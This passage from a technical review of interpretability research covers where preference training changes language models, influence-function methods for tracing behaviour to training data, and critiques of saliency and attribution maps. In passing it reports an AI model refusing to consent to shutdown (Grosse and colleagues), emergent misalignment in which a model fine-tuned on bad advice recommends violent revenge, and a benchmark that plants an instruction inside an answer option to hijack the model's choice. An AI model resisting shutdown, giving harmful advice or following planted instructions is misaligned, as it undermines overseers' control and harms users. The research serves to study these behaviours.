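Even if training does change 98 percent of a model's weights, that would not settle whether the change is local. A rank-one update can change every weight in a matrix, and most of the changed weights might have no effect on the behaviour of interest.

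### Six methods in three models

The broadest evidence that the change depends on the method comes from Sinha and colleagues, who compared six ways to train on preferences. The table shows how accurately their linear probes distinguished preferred from rejected responses at the best-performing layer.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
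| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO raised the probes' accuracy in all three models. DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen but had almost no effect in SmolLM.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between DPO and SimPO, which used the same preference data, learning rate and batch size. DPO lowered probe accuracy by about four points in two of the models and SimPO did not, so the loss function probably made a difference. DPO had no such effect in SmolLM, which suggests that the starting model matters too.

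The other contrasts are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues probed each model on the version of the dataset that matched its training method, and the KTO version consists of single rated responses rather than pairs, so KTO's high accuracy may partly reflect easier test data. They attribute that accuracy to KTO's heavier penalty on undesirable responses, but the settings they list weight desirable and undesirable responses equally. GRPO and PPO shared a dataset, but only PPO had a penalty for drifting from the starting model. ORPO ran at ten times DPO's learning rate, and the Llama model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12. ORPO's results may reflect damage from an excessive learning rate more than the method itself.

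Sinha and colleagues also looked for changes in individual features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, and followed one strongly active feature in each model family. ORPO weakened this feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. They then trained crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for two models. In these, DPO appeared to rotate features that the two models share, and ORPO appeared to weaken them.

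These tools were small, and some did not work well. The sparse autoencoders had 4,096 features and were trained on 200,000 tokens. The paper follows features numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132, which are too high for a dictionary of that size, so either the description or the numbering is wrong. About 95 percent of the crosscoders' features were dead, meaning they had stopped activating by the end of training.

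The study's design also limits what it can show about location, because all six methods trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices alone and left the MLP weights fixed. The starting models were already chat assistants, so the experiment shows the effects of further preference training, not how a model first becomes aligned. It gives reasonable evidence that methods differ in their effects on activations, but none about whether unrestricted training would spread changes across the network.

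Another comparison suggests that methods differ in how widely they change attention. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions a fifth option containing an instruction to select it, and trained Qwen3-8B to resist the instruction. The rate at which the added option turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell by similar amounts, from 18.3 percent to 15.4 percent with DPO and 14.3 percent with PPO. In the heat maps, DPO concentrated the remaining excess attention to the added option in fewer heads, while PPO reduced the excess more evenly. But the DPO run used four times the LoRA rank, ten times the learning rate and different training data, so the difference may not come from the algorithms.

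### Which layers matter?

Studies of which layers matter most seem to contradict each other. Much of the evidence for locality points to the middle layers, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, found that the bottom layers mattered most. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then used DPO to train only a few of its 32 layers, freezing the rest. They scored the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against those of a reference model.

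| Layers trained with DPO | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 3.6% |
| Top layer | 8.2% |
| Top three | 10.4% |
| Bottom layer | 24.8% |
| Bottom three | 25.3% |
| All 32 | 26.2% |

Training the bottom layer alone produced 94 percent of the gain from training the whole model. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, it produced about 70 percent. Training only the top layer lowered the MT-Bench score from about 6.7 to 5.7.

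The experiment covers one model and one learning rate, and it leaves out the middle layers. The learning rate could matter a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B at the same rate, it scored 31.0 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 45.5 percent at a tenth of that rate. The top layers might have done better at a different rate.

They also inserted an extra layer below the bottom one, initialized to pass its input through unchanged, and trained only that layer, so every original weight stayed the same. The result scored 24.4 percent in Llama, close to full DPO, and 45.1 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, where full DPO scored 45.5 percent. A model with no changes in its original layers can therefore score nearly the same as one with changes throughout, so the behaviour does not determine where the weights changed.

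The next table sets these answers beside the others.

| Study | Training | What it measured | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | SFT | Size of the weight change | Upper layers |
| Harada and colleagues | SFT | Correlation of weight change with improvement | About 60% of the way up |
| Zhao and colleagues | SFT with LoRA | Score when only some layers train | Middle 60% of layers |
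| Zhu and colleagues | DPO | Score when only some layers train | Bottom layers |
| Chaudhury | Public chat model | Effect of patching into the base model | Middle layers |
| Sinha and colleagues | Six methods with LoRA | Probe accuracy, in Llama | Layer 11 to layer 25, depending on the method |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO | Fall in output along a toxicity probe | Later layers |

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure the change. Harada and colleagues, for example, got two different answers from the same models. Probe accuracy indicates where information is readable, but an earlier layer may have put it there. The toxicity study used a probe from the final layer, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the role of later layers.

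Freezing experiments measure how well training a single layer can produce the whole change. The bottom layer has an advantage here because all the other layers process its output and can build on a small shift, while the top layer can adjust only the last step.

The results for the bottom and the middle could both be true of one model. If DPO trained only the bottom layer, comparing weights would locate the change there, but patching could still locate it in the middle, because the activations there carry the effects of changes lower down.

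Differences in measurement do not explain everything. Zhao and colleagues also trained some layers and froze the rest, but found that training only the bottom fifth made performance worse. They used SFT with LoRA and a test of school mathematics, whereas Zhu and colleagues used DPO and judged conversation, so the useful layers may depend on the task or the method. Sinha and colleagues kept the measure and the starting model fixed, and the best layer for the probe in Llama still moved from 11 to 24 after KTO and to 25 after ORPO. That shift may overstate the change, because probe accuracy tends to have two peaks, one below the middle of the network and one above it, and a modest change in their relative heights can move the maximum a long way. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the measure would require applying weight comparison, probing, patching and freezing to the same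 models, trained by several methods on the same data, which none of the studies in the table did.

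## The view that behaviour should be traced to training data

Some researchers think it is more useful to know which training examples taught a model a behaviour than where in the network the behaviour arises. Editing weights by hand is difficult, whereas developers routinely remove, rewrite or add training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies data filtering as the main use of this knowledge. If developers knew which examples had produced a harmful behaviour, they could leave those examples out when training the next model, and the mechanism behind the behaviour might never form.

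This approach also lets researchers study a large model without first working out its algorithms. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) started from puzzling responses, such as an AI assistant refusing to consent to being shut down. They wanted to know whether the assistant was repeating passages from its training data or drawing on something more abstract.

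The simplest way to trace a response to its sources is to search the training data for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool described by Barez and colleagues, finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in a training set of trillions of tokens. This works for memorized facts and quotations. But a match does not show that the example affected the response, and examples that share none of the response's wording can still affect it. Estimating how much an example affected the response requires gradients.

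### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over n examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum, the gradient must again be zero:

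∇J(θ_new) + ε ∇L(z, θ_new) = 0

Because ∇J was zero at the old minimum, its value at a nearby point is approximately H(θ_new − θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this and solving for the change in the weights gives

θ_new − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A behaviour can be any number f(θ) that has a gradient, such as the log-probability of a particular response. For a small change in the weights, f changes by its gradient times that change. The influence of z on the behaviour, per unit of extra weight, is therefore

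influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The example's loss gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The behaviour gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in behaviour. Setting ε to −1/n estimates the effect of removing the example.

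Fitting a single number to the data 1, 2 and 6 shows how accurate this method is. With the loss ½(θ − z)², the best fit is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The loss gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on the fit is +3. Multiplying this influence by −1/3 estimates the effect of removing the example, which is a change of −1. The predicted fit is therefore 2, while the actual fit without the example is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

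| Example removed | Predicted fit | True fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

The formula underestimates every change by a third because it uses the curvature of all three examples, but removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. In this simple model, the error shrinks as the dataset grows, and would be 0.1 percent with 1,000 examples. Even with three examples, the formula ranks them correctly, and a developer who wants to filter data often needs only the ranking.

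The method is attractive mainly because it takes less compute than retraining. A researcher can multiply the behaviour gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example.

### What the score estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a large network. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before it converges, when the gradient is not zero and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

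Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and true retraining into five parts. Three accounted for most of it:

- Retraining from a random start can reach a different minimum from the one that training would reach by continuing from the current weights.
- Researchers add a damping term λ to make the Hessian invertible, which has the effect of penalizing movement away from the current weights.
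- If training stopped early, resuming it without one example changes the model partly because it trains for longer.

The other two parts were the error from treating a curved function as linear and the error from approximating the inverse. Both were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks they tested.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence scores give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they called the proximal Bregman response. It is the solution to this problem, where θ₀ stands for the weights at which training stopped:

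minimize (1/n) Σᵢ D(new output on xᵢ, old output on xᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs. When ε is zero, the minimum is exactly at θ₀, even if training never converged. Repeating the derivation for this problem gives

influence = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

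G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. For the usual losses it never has negative curvature, so adding λ always makes it invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasizes that this formula gives the exact influence for the new problem rather than an approximation for the old one.

The score therefore estimates how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example slightly better or worse while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same. But a developer who plans to delete the example and retrain needs to know what the retrained model would do. This is a problem for the data-tracing view, whose main practical argument is that developers can change the data and retrain.

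Bae and colleagues regard part of the gap as harmless, because the effect of training for longer is unrelated to the example. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious and expect the score to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. Tests on language models have given mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings.

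### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with seven billion weights, G would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The usual workaround is EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models with up to 52 billion weights. It works in four steps.

1. Ignore the curvature between different weight matrices, so that each matrix has its own separate block of G.
2. Approximate each block by two small matrices. At each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activations that enter it and the gradient that flows back to its output. One small matrix records how the activations vary together, and the other does the same for the returning gradients. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this replaces about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers with 34 million.
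3. Find the main axes of the two small matrices, then measure again how much the actual gradients vary along each combined axis. This corrects some of the error from the second step.
4. Add the damping term to each of these variances and divide by the result, which has the same effect as multiplying by the inverse.

The remaining computation is the gradient of every candidate example. For a whole pretraining corpus, this would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues sometimes considered only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the response, which hides any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. For most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, computing each gradient once and comparing it with many responses at a time. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that computing every gradient is much less of an obstacle.

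In the 52-billion-weight model, the passage that most influenced the shutdown refusal came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, talks with a crew that is about to leave it behind. The passage shared few words with the response. In an 810-million-weight model, the most influential passages merely contained phrases such as "continue existing".

For the eight responses that Grosse and colleagues examined closely, no single training sequence explained a response by itself. None had an influence above 1, the level at which adding one more copy of the sequence would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. At least for behaviour learned in pretraining, an explanation can therefore be spread across many training sequences, just as it can be spread across many weights.

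TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. A plain gradient step on example z with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L(z), so it lowers the loss on a test example by approximately η∇L(test) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over several saved checkpoints:

score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

This accounts for when an example's gradient was large, but it assumes plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the actual step can point in a different direction. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that can correct for this by normalizing gradients with Adam's running average of their squares.

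Leaving out the curvature can also change which examples score highest. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and an example's gradient is 10 along the steep direction and 1 along the shallow one. If the behaviour depends equally on both, the steep direction contributes ten times as much as the shallow one to a plain dot product, but only a tenth as much after dividing by the curvature. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores matched the proximal Bregman response better than dot products did, in small networks and in the 810-million-weight language model.

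TRAK began as a less compute-intensive alternative to *datamodels*, a method that trains many models on random subsets of the data and uses regression to estimate how each example's presence affects an output. TRAK approximates a trained model as linear in its weights, estimates each example's influence from compressed gradients, and averages the results over a few trained models. Barez and colleagues report that it achieves similar quality to datamodels with much less compute.

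The compression uses random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix. This shortens each gradient to perhaps a few hundred numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, combined this with gradient cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths so that an example cannot score highly just because its gradient is large. They computed the similarity only at the end of training, which is faster than TracIn but ignores the earlier stages of training.

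MAGIC, the most faithful method that Quirke and colleagues implement, differentiates through every step of training to find how the weight on each example affects the final behaviour. They recommend using the method closest to MAGIC that is feasible. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of training, which developers of open models often do not release, so outsiders can usually apply it only to their own fine-tuning runs.

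### Turning a behaviour into a gradient

Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of one response as the behaviour. That suits a question about a particular sentence, but there are countless ways to give harmful advice. Quirke and colleagues describe a way to cover many of them at once, which uses the same idea as GRPO. A researcher samples several responses to each prompt, has another language model score them, and weights the gradient of each response by how far its score is from the average for that prompt:

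∇f = Σₖ (rₖ − r̄) ∇ log P(yₖ | x)

Suppose a judge gives three responses 8, 8 and 2 points for good behaviour. Subtracting the average of 6 gives weights of +2, +2 and −4. These sum to zero, so anything the three gradients have in common cancels out, leaving the difference between the good responses and the bad one. Reversing the signs gives the gradient for misbehaviour.

Paulo and colleagues used this method to study which harmful training examples mattered most in emergent misalignment. Earlier work had mostly treated whole datasets as harmful or harmless. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, then sampled ten responses from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions. Because the weights are centred, the resulting gradient does not favour examples simply for being written in English or giving advice.

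This gradient inherits any mistakes the judge makes, and a prompt contributes nothing to it if all the prompt's responses get the same score. Ten samples would usually not include a behaviour that appears in one response out of a thousand. The method therefore works better for diagnosing behaviour that a model shows often than for finding the source of a rare failure.

### Which layers an example acted through

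Tracing a behaviour to data does not have to mean giving up on location. Because EK-FAC ignores the curvature between weight matrices, the influence score is a sum of separate terms, which researchers can group by layer:

influence = Σ_ℓ −∇f_ℓ · (G_ℓ + λ_ℓI)⁻¹ ∇L_ℓ(z)

Each term estimates how much the example changes the behaviour through layer ℓ, but how the influence is split between layers depends heavily on how one treats curvature. In the two-weight network f = b · a · x, with a = 10, b = 0.1 and a target of 2, replacing b accounted for nearly all of the change in output. The table shows how much influence each weight gets if that is the only training example and the behaviour is the network's output.

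| Treatment of curvature | Weight a | Weight b |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient dot product) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Separate curvature, damping of 1 for both | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Separate curvature, damping of a tenth of each weight's own curvature | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last row is a tie because b has both a much larger gradient and a much larger curvature than a, and these differences cancel. Either weight could supply the missing output if it moved far enough. Ignoring the curvature between them means scoring each weight as if the other were frozen.

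The damping rule in the last row is essentially the one Grosse and colleagues used, with a whole layer in place of each weight. They took 50 prompts with their responses, most of which came from other sources, and used the 52-billion-weight model to find the 500 most influential sequences for each pair. On average, influence was spread almost evenly across the network's layers. The example suggests that some of this evenness could come from scaling each layer by its own curvature.

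Differences between responses are more informative, since the same scaling applied to all of them. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. Grosse and colleagues also repeated the search using only one third of the layers at a time. For a response about superintelligent AI, the top result from the middle layers was a passage arguing that a machine with a goal would try to avoid being switched off. The top result from the upper layers was about businesses and shared the phrase "survive and thrive" with the response.

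Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for pretrained models, so their results are evidence about pretraining, not alignment. The analysis also covered only MLP weights. They say their results help explain how the model became able to give a response before fine-tuning, rather than why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

*LAYERIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses layerwise influence to judge how well pretraining has prepared each layer for a given task. For each layer, it adds up the positive influence scores of the training examples on validation loss and treats a high total as a sign that the layer needs more training. When the totals were used to decide how many LoRA adapters each layer of Mistral-7B should get, average accuracy on five tasks was 82.3 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the best existing scheme. When they were used to decide how much of each layer to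 delete, accuracy after removing half the weights was 58.8 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for deleting the same share of every layer.

These gains are small, and it is unclear what the totals measure, because the paper describes a positive score as raising the validation loss in one passage and lowering it in another. Askari and colleagues also repeated the allocation with TracIn instead of a method that uses the Hessian. Across the five datasets, the correlation between the two allocations ranged from −0.69 to 0.44. They conclude that methods without the Hessian fail to capture how well each layer is trained, but the disagreement alone shows only that a layerwise map can change almost completely with the formula used, not which allocation is right.

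### Concepts as targets

In February 2026, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, proposed changing the target of the calculation from the model's output to something inside the model. They choose a direction v in the activations of one layer that represents a concept. It can come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder, or be a "persona vector", a direction associated with a trait such as evil or sycophancy. The behaviour then becomes the strength of that concept when the model processes a test input:

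f(θ) = v · a_ℓ(x, θ)

where a_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. The gradient of this quantity replaces the gradient of an output, and the rest of the influence calculation stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues argue that standard scores tend to find examples that resemble a response superficially. The gradient of a response reflects its topic, wording and format as well as the trait of interest, and the formula does not separate them. A concept direction specifies in advance which aspect matters. They cite earlier work in which simple word matching rivalled influence methods at finding the training examples behind a fact.

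Kowal and colleagues' main example is a response from a misaligned Qwen2.5-7B that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They used sparse autoencoder features to sort the training examples into topics, then added up each topic's influence. With standard scores, the leading topics included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. With Concept Influence, they included criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, and most of these topics' influence came from the harmful half of the training data. In retraining tests, Concept Influence scores were also better than standard ones at selecting data to filter.

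The illustration covers only one response, and the contrast may be smaller in other settings. Grosse and colleagues used standard scores throughout and found mostly superficial matches in their smallest model but thematic ones in their largest. The judge-weighted gradient addresses the same problem, because subtracting good responses from bad ones removes much of what they share. Kowal and colleagues compared their method with gradients from the responses that showed the trait most strongly, not with this centred version.

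Choosing a direction also means the method will miss examples that produce the behaviour without acting through that direction. Weights above the chosen layer cannot affect the activations at that layer, so they contribute nothing to the score. Kowal and colleagues used layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves out half of the model's 32 layers.

They also show how to reach much faster methods by simplifying the formula in stages. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and then doing the same with the term that links the test input to the training input, leaves only the match between v and the training example's gradient at layer ℓ. A rough substitute for that gradient is the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response to the same prompt. Dropping the model's own response leaves the simplest version, the *vector filter*:

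score = v · a_ℓ(training example)

For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to compute the Hessian. The filter can also run on the base model before fine-tuning. But it measures only how strongly an example expresses the concept, so it can give a high score to a response the model would already have produced, even though training on it would change very little.

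## The view that attribution maps are not evidence until tested

The three views so far rely on methods that rank layers, neurons, directions or training examples. A ranking always puts something first, even if the model never learned the behaviour in question. Sceptics therefore want to know what map the same method would have produced for a model without that behaviour. Much of their evidence comes from saliency maps, which score parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt.

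### From a gradient to a map

The plain gradient scores each part xᵢ of the input by the slope of the output f with respect to it, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the value of xᵢ itself. Both scores can be zero for an input that determined the answer. Consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both methods give x a score of 0, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

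Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the full rise in output. The scores for all parts of an input always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. But the scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 along the whole line, so x gets a score of 0.

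Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of an activation patch without running it:

effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × slope of the output at the old activation

Attribution patching is faster than patching each component separately. Patching k components on n examples takes on the order of n × k runs of the model, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Attribution patching scores every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

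This first-order estimate can be too low or too high. In the table's saturation example, x is an activation that a researcher patches.

| Patch | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| x from 0 to 2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Syed, Rager and Conmy compared estimated with true effects in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effect. In the case they examined most closely, the effect levelled off as the activation moved, as in the table's second row. The method still beat an existing automated search for circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task, perhaps because finding circuits requires only a rough ranking of connections.

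Hanna and colleagues later combined attribution patching with integrated gradients to approximate the true effect more closely. But Méloux and colleagues analyzed this combined method in 2025 and found that its circuits varied with minor experimental choices (cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025).

### Do maps change when the model does?

If an attribution map explains what a model learned, destroying what the model learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized those labels with more than 95 percent accuracy.

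The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces cleaner pictures. Its maps did not change when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately.

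Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an early version of this work. Their reply, *A Note about* (2018), showed that the method's apparent failure on handwritten digits came from two choices in the analysis. The analysis took absolute values, which discarded the signs. It also counted black pixels, nearly 80 percent of a typical image, which score exactly zero in any network because they match the black baseline. With the signs kept, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to zero. They added that their reply did not show attribution methods to be trustworthy. The two sides now disagree little about the numbers, but a person looking at the two networks' maps could still easily miss the difference.

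*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) questioned the test itself. In a picture of a single digit, an untrained network's map may highlight the digit, as a correct map should. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map would look different from an untrained network's. In one, a network saw two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to classify only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed the test. They concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

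A map of pure noise also passes, because it changes completely whenever the model does. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that uncorrelated noise gets nearly the best possible score on the usual similarity measure. When they instead blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the model's output, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient.

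They also found that randomizing a layer can leave a model largely intact. In a network with skip connections, which carry each layer's input around it, the output scores before and after randomization remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also remain similar. The residual stream in a transformer works the same way, so randomizing one layer may be a weak test of an attribution map for a language model.

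### Unstable maps and unanswerable questions

Saliency maps can change even when the model and its answer stay the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly made each pixel slightly lighter or darker in 512 correctly classified images. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. With deliberately chosen changes, they could move the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it.

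Ghorbani and colleagues found similar problems with influence functions. For a network that tells roses from sunflowers, deliberate changes to a test image left on average only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. Random changes had a milder effect. As they point out, the network's sensitivity itself changes sharply between the original and altered images. The gradient correctly measures that sensitivity at both, so the method isn't necessarily at fault. But a map computed from one prompt may describe that prompt more than the model.

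A stable score can still fail to answer the question being asked. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Here, linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, the method scores each input on its own function. With only one input and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(0). Each function in the table goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so the score at x = 2 is 1 for all of them.

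| Function | Score at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | None |
| x/2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | Output falls |

The theorem extends this to neural networks with many inputs. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, there are two models, one behaving each way, that receive the same score. Any rule that uses the score to tell the two behaviors apart has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to at most 1, so it does no better than a coin flip.

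This is a worst-case result, and attribution might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. The plain gradient could do better on tabular data, though not on images, and it is provably reliable for small enough changes. The researchers recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it by changing the input and running the model again.

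Attribution maps can also mislead when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features largely duplicate one another. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. Chaudhury singled out layer 8 of a transformer, but scoring neighbouring layers as a group may also be safer.

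### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that case. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, to the images of one class. Adding the cue to another image switched the answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time in the faulty models and less than 10 percent of the time in the sound ones.

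When an image contained the tag, saliency maps highlighted it in faulty models, but they tended to highlight it in sound models too. For the hand X-rays, the sound models' maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map that marked only the tag, and 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend using a dog classifier. Participants who didn't know about the cues gave faulty models a median rating of 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw only the predictions. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Participants who saw rankings of influential training images gave both sound and faulty models a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the cues. The only group to reject the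 faulty models, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and used a method that tests for a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion. It compares explanations from models with and without a cue, and argues that some explanations may reveal cues the user didn't know about. Researchers studying alignment training can often make a similar comparison, because they have the base model. But a base model and its tuned version differ in many ways, so a difference between their maps may not reflect the change being studied.

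### Statistical null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability needs safeguards against similar errors. Researchers should run the same analysis on null models, networks that lack the mechanism in question, and calculate

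p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of null models)

It applies this to BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and a probe can use it.

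Other findings passed the test. BERT's middle layers identified parts of speech better than the random copies did. In the small model Pythia-160m, the final layers encoded the locations of places better than networks with randomized layers did, although the starting vectors for the place names already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Even so, comparing a network with chance can greatly exaggerate what it has learned.

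Null models don't help when several explanations are correct. Suppose components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B or both will reproduce the output perfectly. To tell these circuits apart, a researcher can set A to 1 when the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1, while a circuit without A predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal this kind of redundancy. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, with a measure of uncertainty.

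The paper answers the objection that better methods, not statistics, will solve these problems by arguing that most improvements so far, such as comparing probes with random baselines, have been statistical. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. On this view, the middle layers in Chaudhury's map are a reasonable place to start, but the map alone cannot establish that alignment training acted there.

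### From maps of inputs to maps of weights

Most of this evidence is about image classifiers, and only some of it applies to maps of where training changed a model. The evidence about saturation does apply, because the DPO gradient shrinks for pairs the model has learned to separate. After training, the gradient may therefore be smallest for whatever the model learned best.

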